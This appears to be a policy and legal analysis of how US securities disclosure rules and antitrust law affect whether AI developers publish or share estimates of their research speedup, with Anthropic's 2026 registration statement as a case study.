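Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements and half-truths. A half-truth is a statement that misleads by leaving out something important. The rule does not require companies to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose.

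The Court applied this strictly in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. Its shares fell about 41% in 2018 after it announced that customers were renting less storage. An investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the threat. The Court held unanimously that a pure omission, in which a company says nothing on a subject, cannot support a private lawsuit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information.

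A developer that publishes nothing about the pace of its research is therefore fairly safe from such a lawsuit, even if its speedup is only 1.1. It takes more risk if it tells investors that its research is advancing rapidly because AI writes 90% of its code, while its own documents show a speedup of 1.1. Reporting only the share of code that AI writes is safer, because disclosing one fact does not oblige a company to disclose every related fact.

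This weakens Grossman's conclusion that a law against lying is enough to make firms disclose. A rule against half-truths adds legal risk to publishing but not to staying silent. In the fixed-cost example, an expected legal cost of 0.1 per disclosure would raise the threshold from 1 to 1.2 and keep a tenth of developers silent.

### When a speedup is material

A misleading statement breaks the rule only if it concerns something material. In *TSC v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders needed to know before voting on a takeover, the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. An omitted fact meets the test if disclosing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available.

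The same figure can therefore be material one month and not the next. Before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, investors would have learned a good deal from a private estimate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. They would have learned less from it after METR put the acceleration at about 2.

*Basic* concerned a company that had denied being in merger talks when it was. The Court judged uncertain events by their probability and their size relative to the company. Suppose a higher speedup gives a developer a 40% chance of releasing a major product a year early, and an early release would add $25 billion to the developer's value. The expected gain is $10 billion. That is 10% of the value of a $100 billion company, which investors would surely want to know about, but only 0.3% of the value of a $3 trillion one.

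However, SEC staff warned in 1999 against assuming that an accounting error below 5% is immaterial, because a small error can hide something important, such as a loss. Similarly, a low speedup could matter more than its direct effect on profits suggests if the company had built its strategy around automating research.

### What the SEC's rules cover

Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of required disclosures, applies to annual reports and the documents companies file before selling shares to the public. None of its items mentions research productivity, but several could cover it.

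| Rule | What it requires | When it could cover a speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Item 101 (business) | Material facts about products, competition and staff, including measures that managers use to run the company | Managers rely on the figure, or the company's competitive position depends on it |
| Item 105 (risk factors) | The main things that make the investment risky | Research could outrun the company's safeguards, or fall behind that of rivals |
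| Item 303 (known trends) | Trends reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income | Faster research changes costs or release dates enough to affect results |
| Form 8-K (current events) | Prompt reports of listed events, usually within four business days | Rarely, since no item covers research productivity |
| Regulation FD (fair disclosure) | Public release of material information that a listed company gives to selected investors or analysts | An executive tells a fund manager the figure |

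Regulation FD does not stop a developer from briefing an evaluator such as METR. It covers disclosures to investors and market professionals, and it exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential. It also applies mainly to statements by senior officials and investor relations staff, so a researcher who mentions the speedup to a friend is unlikely to trigger it.

SEC guidance from 2020 calls on companies that publish a performance measure to define it, describe how they calculate it and disclose any important change in method. The guidance would cover the share of code written by AI or the amount of code per engineer, both of which depend heavily on what the company counts.

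The SEC has added few disclosure requirements specific to AI. According to the Social Science Research Council, 56% of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their latest annual reports in 2024, but SEC staff repeatedly had to ask companies for more detail. The council also collected 7,856 AI-related reports of current events, filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all covered business matters such as contracts and financial results, and few discussed risks. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together filed less than 1% of these reports.

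The council proposed a dedicated item for AI incidents and a standing section on AI in annual reports. A more relevant proposal came in December 2025, when a committee of investors that advises the SEC recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and report its material effects on their internal operations. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on the existing general rules. In January 2026, he invited comments on revising Regulation S-K so that companies would not have to disclose immaterial information. A specific duty to report research speedups would conflict with that approach.

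### A listed conglomerate

Suppose the AI unit of a large listed company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, raises its research speedup from 1.2 to 2. If the company is worth $3 trillion and the expected gain is $10 billion, its lawyers could reasonably conclude that the change is immaterial. The company could then keep quiet, because Item 303 would not apply either unless managers expected the faster research to affect the whole company's revenue or income.

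A company could lose its freedom to stay silent about a research speedup through its own conduct. If an executive told analysts that AI had made little difference to research, the statement would be false. If the speedup were material and the executive revealed it to one large shareholder, Regulation FD would require the company to publish it. The company also could not buy back its own shares while keeping a material speedup secret, because it would be trading on inside information. Many large technology companies buy back shares regularly, so a dramatic speedup would be awkward to keep secret for long.

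Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was accurate when made. A conglomerate that reported a speedup of 1.8 and later measured 1.4 might have no duty to publish the lower figure, as long as it stopped repeating the old one.

The law therefore requires less disclosure from a conglomerate than from a specialist developer with the same speedup. Google's silence about its research speedup is thus weaker evidence that the speedup is small than the same silence would be in the prospectus of a company that sells little besides AI.

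### A private developer raising money

A private company that sells shares only to wealthy or professional investors doesn't have to give them any particular document. Regulation S-K and Regulation FD do not apply, so it can tell one investor about its research speedup without telling another. The rule against fraud still applies, and the founder of the shopping app Nate was charged with securities fraud.

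Large investors can demand more disclosure than the law requires. A fund considering a $5 billion investment can ask for the research speedup and the records behind it, promise to keep them confidential, and walk away if the developer refuses. The promise of confidentiality removes most of the proprietary cost of disclosing. The investor also knows exactly which question a developer has declined to answer. Unravelling should therefore work better in these private talks than in public, although the public doesn't learn the result.

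Employees who own shares are in a weaker position. In 2011 the SEC charged Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin treatments, with buying back employees' shares at low prices without telling them that outside investors had valued the company much higher. A private AI developer that bought shares from its employees while hiding a large and material research speedup could face a similar charge.

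OpenAI and Anthropic may not stay private. According to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), OpenAI filed for a public offering on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic submitted its draft. OpenAI would face much stricter rules if it completed the offering.

### A company going public

Before first selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, which contains the prospectus that investors read. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules require. The Supreme Court contrasted the two laws because Macquarie's silence could have supported a lawsuit under Section 11. Buyers do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

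In the threshold model, this liability adds a cost to withholding the figure. Suppose publishing it costs a developer 0.4, because of rivals, and omitting it has an expected legal cost of 0.3. The threshold is then 1 + 2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 1.2, and the share of developers that stay silent falls from 40% to 10%.

Section 11 puts more pressure on companies to disclose bad news than good news, because buyers can recover money only if the shares fall below the offer price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a serious omission came to light and the shares fell 20% below the offer price as a result, buyers could claim about $16 billion. They could claim nothing for an omitted fact that would have raised the price. Section 11 is therefore most effective at getting companies to disclose the low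 figures they tend to withhold when disclosure is voluntary.

Forecasts carry more legal risk in an initial public offering than later. Since 1995, a "safe harbour" has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements if the company includes meaningful warnings or does not know the forecast is false, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. A company going public can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine that specific warnings may make a forecast harmless, though this protection is less certain. Neither protection covers statements about the past, such as how much code AI wrote in September.

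A developer preparing an offering therefore has reason to disclose historical counts rather than estimates of future acceleration. It must also be careful with publicity outside the prospectus, because regulators can treat promotional claims made around the time of the offering as an illegal offer of shares.

### How a company can protect its trade secrets

In the contracts they file, companies may redact only immaterial details that they normally keep private. They cannot redact any part of the prospectus itself. If the rules require companies to disclose a material fact, they must do so even if rivals could use it.

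This poses only a limited threat to trade secrets, because the rules usually require companies to disclose results and not methods. A developer might have to tell investors that automated research is central to its plans and that progress has accelerated, but it would rarely have to explain how it organises its agents or which experiments failed. Securities law therefore divides information in roughly the same way as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment, with conclusions public and methods private.

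The review process offers further protection by letting a company submit its first drafts to the SEC in confidence, as Anthropic did on 1 June, almost five months before its public filing. If SEC staff ask for evidence behind a claim, the company can supply the records separately and request that the SEC withhold them from the public. Staff could in principle check a code count against internal logs this way. But the SEC does not vouch for a filing's accuracy, so investors depend mainly on the company's fear of liability. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy.

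### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing on 2, 10 and 17 November. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the final price was $83 and that the shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50. Someone who bought at the opening price and later sold at $90 would have lost money but could recover nothing under Section 11, which counts losses only from the $83 offer price.

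*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement through automated research, and reports that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without this. That affects what else the company has to disclose. A developer can plausibly call its research speedup immaterial if it treats automated research as an experiment, but this is much harder once it has told investors that its survival depends on automating research.

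Anthropic did not expect that it could safely use Claude to build successive generations of leading models without meaningful human oversight, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge of development.

The filing's risk factors follow the same strategy. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which went public in June. Fear of lawsuits alone cannot explain the difference, because both companies were making a first offering without the safe harbour. Anthropic depends more on AI than SpaceX does, and it has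 always presented itself as worried about AI's dangers. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing played down the danger considerably.

The passages on acceleration changed twice in just over two weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies the warning about the threshold as new in the first amendment, and Zinner compares all three versions.

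| Filing | Threshold for dramatic acceleration | Noticing an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | No warning that the company was about to meet it | Might notice one only after it had happened |
| 2 November | "May imminently meet" it | Had failed to notice one in time in the past |
| 10 November | Had met it, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Same admission |

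On 9 November, Anthropic published that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The determination of 10 November did not contradict this, because the filing was based on expectations, which also count under the policy. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when.

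### Whether liability changed the figures

The code figures in the filing are larger than those Anthropic volunteered in June. Europa Press reports that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September and average daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level.

| Measure | June essay | Registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% of merged code (May) | Over 90% of code contributions (September) |
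| Code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level for the typical engineer (second quarter) | Over 45 times the 2024 average (third quarter) |

A rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter would be extraordinary, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The essay described the typical engineer, while the filing gave an average, which a few people running many agents can raise a lot. Suppose nine out of ten engineers produce 8 times as much code as before, and the tenth produces 378 times as much. The typical engineer is still at 8, but the average is (9 × 8 + 378)/10 = 45. Code "contributed" may also include more than code "merged". Some of the increase is probably real, since Anthropic's use of agents was growing quickly.

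The difference matters to anyone estimating a research speedup. Under Kwa's simplest assumptions, 8 times as much code implied research about 1.8 times as fast. The same method gives a speedup of 2.8 times for 45 times as much code. An investor who didn't notice that the figure had changed from a typical engineer's to an average could conclude that the speedup had risen by more than half in three months.

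Liability doesn't seem to have made the code figures more cautious. They are more exact about dates, as one would expect from lawyers who want every number to match a record. The filing compares the three months to 30 September 2026 with the full year 2024, but giving exact periods doesn't make the measure itself more informative.

Investors also received figures for revenue per employee, which accountants can check more easily. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to over $6.6 million a year later. The increase shows how fast the business was growing relative to its staff, but almost nothing about the research speedup, because revenue also depends on customer demand, prices and chip supply.

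The changes to the risk factors are better evidence that liability mattered. The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled against companies that describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), Google's parent had repeated general warnings about security without disclosing that it had found a flaw exposing users' data. In *In re Facebook* (2023), the company had warned that outsiders could misuse its data when it knew that one already had. In its first version, Anthropic warned that it "may not" notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened, which is the change a careful lawyer would have recommended.

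Under Section 11, a registration statement is also judged as of the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had determined on 10 November that it met the threshold and kept selling shares with a document that said it "may imminently" do so, buyers would have had an obvious complaint. Anthropic had already promised to publish more about acceleration, so the law may have changed only when it did so. Still, investors learned of the admission before the sale, when it could affect what they paid.

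Other explanations are possible. METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the first two amendments, and Anthropic may have reconsidered the evidence. SEC staff may also have asked for clearer wording. Their letters could show whether they did, but the SEC normally releases them no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest.

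The filing does not include a number for the expected acceleration. Investors would have found that the most useful kind of statement, but it is also the kind that has the least legal protection in a first offering. As a listed company, Anthropic now has the safe harbour for its forecasts. Its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, could include a range for the expected acceleration at less legal risk than in the prospectus.

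## How antitrust law limits sharing between rival developers

Antitrust law can stop a developer from privately telling its rivals about its research, even when securities law pushes it to tell investors the same things. Two developers that would both gain from sharing information about their speedups may therefore decide not to, even if neither wants to fix a price or delay a product.

Developers mainly fear private lawsuits, because customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses, and each company involved is liable for the whole sum. Suppose sharing information with a rival is worth $50 million to a developer, and there is a 10% chance that customers later prove it cost them $200 million. If the developer had to pay the tripled damages alone, its expected cost would be $60 million, so it would not share. With ordinary damages, the expected cost would be $20 million,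 so it would share. Federal enforcers cannot remove this risk by promising not to sue. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that their decisions do not bind state attorneys general either.

### What courts ask about an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange of information can be evidence of a secret price-fixing agreement, but it can also break the law by itself.

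In *Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against 18 cardboard box makers that had exchanged price information, even though they had not agreed on prices. The companies accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. On request, they told one another what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. The Court ruled against them because relatively few sellers dominated the market and their boxes were nearly identical, so a seller that knew a rival's price tended to match it.

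*Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard makers that phoned competitors to check prices. The Supreme Court said such exchanges do not always harm competition and can even help it, so judges should consider the industry's structure and the nature of the information. The federal appeals court in New York applied these factors in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), in which an employee accused 14 oil companies, which employed 80–90% of the relevant workers, of sharing salary data to hold down pay. The court let the case proceed. It considered old data safer than current data, averages safer than one company's figures, and public data safer than data that only the participants see. Meetings to discuss the data counted against the companies.

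Frontier AI looks risky on the first of these tests. A White House official argued in March 2026 that concentration was not a problem in AI because there were "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Five labs may be enough for vigorous competition, but *Container* involved 18 companies. If five developers shared the market equally, the usual index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, would be 2,000 (5 × 20²). Under federal merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

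The type of information is more favourable to sharing. Speedups are not prices, and AI models differ more than cardboard boxes, so a developer cannot work out what to charge from a rival's speedup. But it can use the speedup to help predict when the rival's next model will arrive. A developer that learns it is comfortably ahead could delay a release or spend less on research, and its customers would get a worse product than they would have under competition.

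### The guidance that disappeared

Companies used to have a numerical "safety zone" for sharing price and cost data through surveys. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote it for health care, but lawyers relied on it in other industries too. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. The results also had to prevent anyone from identifying a participant's data. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A department official argued that software could now draw useful conclusions about competitors even from old or averaged data.

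For example, suppose five developers learn that their average speedup is 1.8. A developer at 1.4 can then calculate that the other four average (5 × 1.8 − 1.4)/4 = 1.9. If two of the five share their speedups with each other, they can calculate the average of the remaining three.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The guidelines had included a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could still compete, so a venture between two of five equally capable developers could have qualified. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

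The agencies had still not issued a replacement by late 2026. They opened a public inquiry into new guidance on 23 February, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called timely and welcome. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) told them that some technology companies wanted guidance specifically on AI collaborations. In July the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 hints at its current thinking. It would let RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. That limit applies only to RealPage, but it is four times as long as the old three-month minimum.

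The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines are more detailed but no more permissive. Exchanging information that removes uncertainty about a rival's future conduct, such as its prices, output or product features, can be illegal "by object", even if it happens at a single meeting. This means the Commission need not prove any effect on the market. The law also presumes that a company which receives such information and stays in the market will use it, unless the company publicly objects or reports it to the authorities. There is no set age at which data becomes safe to share. Disclosing a speedup alone would probably not reveal enough to be illegal by object, but disclosing it with a planned release date might.

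### Four practices ranked by risk

No court has ruled on an exchange of research speedups, so the ratings in the table are inferences from the cases and guidelines above.

| Practice | United States | European Union | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer publishes its own figure | Low, because there is no agreement | Low, if anyone can read it | Inviting rivals to match a target |
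| A trade body publishes averages | Low to moderate, under the rule of reason | Low to moderate | Recent data, few participants, extra detail for members |
| Developers privately exchange current figures | High, since the market is concentrated and the data are recent, specific and secret | High, and possibly illegal by object | Discussing release dates or spending plans |
| Developers agree to slow down when a figure is reached | Very high, and possibly illegal per se | Very high, as a limit on technical development | Penalties for breaking the agreement |

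For speedup figures, antitrust law mostly favours public disclosure over private exchange. Public disclosure carries the least antitrust risk and also gives investors the most information. A private exchange informs only rivals, while an industry average shows regulators how fast the industry is moving but hides which developer is ahead.

If an outside evaluator released all the developers' figures at once, this would reduce both the legal risk of an exchange and the risk of disclosing first. A court could still review the arrangement, because the developers would have agreed to take part. But customers would see the figures at the same time as rivals, and the developers would not need to meet.

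An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend. Felstead explains that a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output, which is normally illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a justification. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people outside the market.

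Rivals can break European antitrust law by agreeing to limit technology, even without fixing prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The diesel agreement made cars dirtier, though, while an AI slowdown would aim to make products safer.

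Felstead also considers having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The features that would make any pause effective, such as verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

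### How public figures can coordinate rivals

Rivals can coordinate without an agreement if each can see what the other is doing. Suppose two developers each earn 3 a quarter if both hold back on research spending and 2 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 a quarter until the other notices, and after that both race permanently. Each developer values a gain 10% less for every quarter it has to wait.

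A developer that races secretly therefore gains 2 a quarter until the other notices, then loses 1 a quarter. If the other developer notices after three quarters, the gain is worth 5.4 today and the loss 7.3, so both continue to hold back. If it takes four quarters to notice, the gain is worth 6.9 and the loss 6.6, so each prefers to race. By helping developers notice sooner, regular public figures can sustain a slowdown that nobody agreed to. People who want slower frontier development may welcome that, but antitrust enforcers would recognise the mechanism from price-fixing.

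Speedup estimates are probably too rough to support much coordination of this kind. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and a rival could easily take a year to be sure that such a figure had changed. The rival would detect a secret acceleration sooner from counts of chips or training runs.

The FTC can also act against a public statement that invites rivals to collude, even if they ignore it. It settled one such case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told stock analysts on a 2004 call the terms on which it would stop a price war. It settled another with the truck rental company U-Haul in 2010. Proving that rivals accepted an invitation is harder. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, an appeals court found that evidence equally consistent with independent decisions was not enough (cited in Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2016,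 *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*).

The published version of their study, *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (2020), gives the best evidence that companies use disclosure in this way. It uses leniency laws, which make secret price-fixing riskier by letting the first cartel member who provides important evidence escape punishment. Countries adopted or strengthened these laws at different times from 1993 onwards. Bourveau and colleagues weighted each foreign law by the country's share of an American industry's trade, then compared how disclosure changed in more and less affected industries. If Japan accounts for 30% of one industry's trade and 5% of another's, a Japanese law counts six times as much for the first.

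The earlier version covers listed American companies from 1994 to 2012. In industries where the laws mattered more, known cartels tended to break up, and profit margins and prices fell. Companies there also became less likely to redact customer contracts or withhold the names of major customers, and their managers talked more about products on analyst calls. For example, after Japan adopted its programme in 2005, two American makers of storage devices stopped redacting sales contracts.

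In the industry most exposed to each law, the law explained an average of 19% of the variation over time in whether a company redacted customer contracts, 1.92% for customer names and 3.97% for talk about products. These percentages show how closely disclosure followed the laws, not how much more companies disclosed. Companies that began to disclose more had only a "very modest drop" in profitability, according to the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2020). The earlier version found that profits suffered at companies that did not begin to disclose more.

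Coordination is a more likely reason for the companies' increased disclosure than raising money or avoiding lawsuits. The companies did not reveal more about their purchase contracts, and they wrote less about their competitive position, which would have interested investors and antitrust authorities more than rivals. The researchers inferred coordination from this pattern and could not observe it directly. The result also complicates the theory of proprietary costs, since a company may publish information because its rivals can use it.

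### Common limits and the lawsuit over them

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had already asked the US government for help (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder reports that their statement asked for tools to slow AI development if necessary, but did not call for a pause.

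Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not believe it had to wait for an exemption to begin work. The leaders of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind also responded favourably that day, 12 September.

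Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies in California. They argue that the leaders' public statements formed an agreement to slow down, and that the slowdown would make AI subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for rules. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply are both part of the case.

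The antitrust claim looks weak because the leaders welcomed an idea without agreeing on a pace, a date or a trigger. Since *Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff has had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Amodei's request for a waiver also suggests that real negotiations had not begun.

OpenAI's chief scientist created a similar risk in November by proposing common limits when the company published its loss curve. A public proposal that developers stop at the same point resembles an invitation to collude, although this one was also clearly meant to contribute to public policy. Anthropic replied that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, so the two companies had not agreed on one. If both later stopped training at the same loss, a plaintiff could cite the proposal, the reply and the matching conduct as evidence of an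 agreement.

Government support would not necessarily protect developers from antitrust liability. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They carry little antitrust risk because they do not limit what a company develops or when. But the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had propped up prices. If the AI companies added a limit on the speed of development to the Accord, the President's signature alone would not make that limit lawful.

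Felstead notes that a company that slows down because a statute requires it has not conspired with anyone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes speed limits, alongside steps that Anthropic was taking alone.

### A real barrier or an excuse

Those who see antitrust as a real barrier argue that legal uncertainty deters companies even from lawful cooperation. An article in Lawfare suggests a safe harbour modelled on the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* observes that American developers would all benefit from stopping Chinese competitors from training models on American models' outputs, but were not working together to do so.

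Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, speaking personally, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. The administration later described the request as "moat-digging", Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports, and Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Ferguson's argument has some force, since rules that are costly for newcomers and permission to coordinate would both help the leading companies, but those companies could still be right that an exemption is needed.

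Most antitrust specialists take a middle position. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most panelists who answered a question about an agreement to slow down opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a 1984 law, since extended, limits damages to actual losses for research ventures that notify the government. It would not cover an agreement to restrict the members' other research.

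An American waiver would also leave European law in place. Companies in Europe must generally judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore slightly overstates the problem in writing that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver.

Antitrust law is a real barrier to rival developers agreeing on a binding limit on development, and guidance alone might not remove it. But it is a poor excuse for withholding speedup figures, because a developer can publish its own figure or report it confidentially to a regulator without agreeing anything with a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish many internal measures without an antitrust waiver.

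A developer that wants to cooperate with rivals can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The plan could be as narrow as letting an evaluator publish every developer's speedup on the same day. During the pandemic in 2020, the department promised to answer some requests within seven days. A letter would not stop private lawsuits. In September, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If a developer blames antitrust law for its silence but never asks for a letter, outsiders have reason to suspect another motive.
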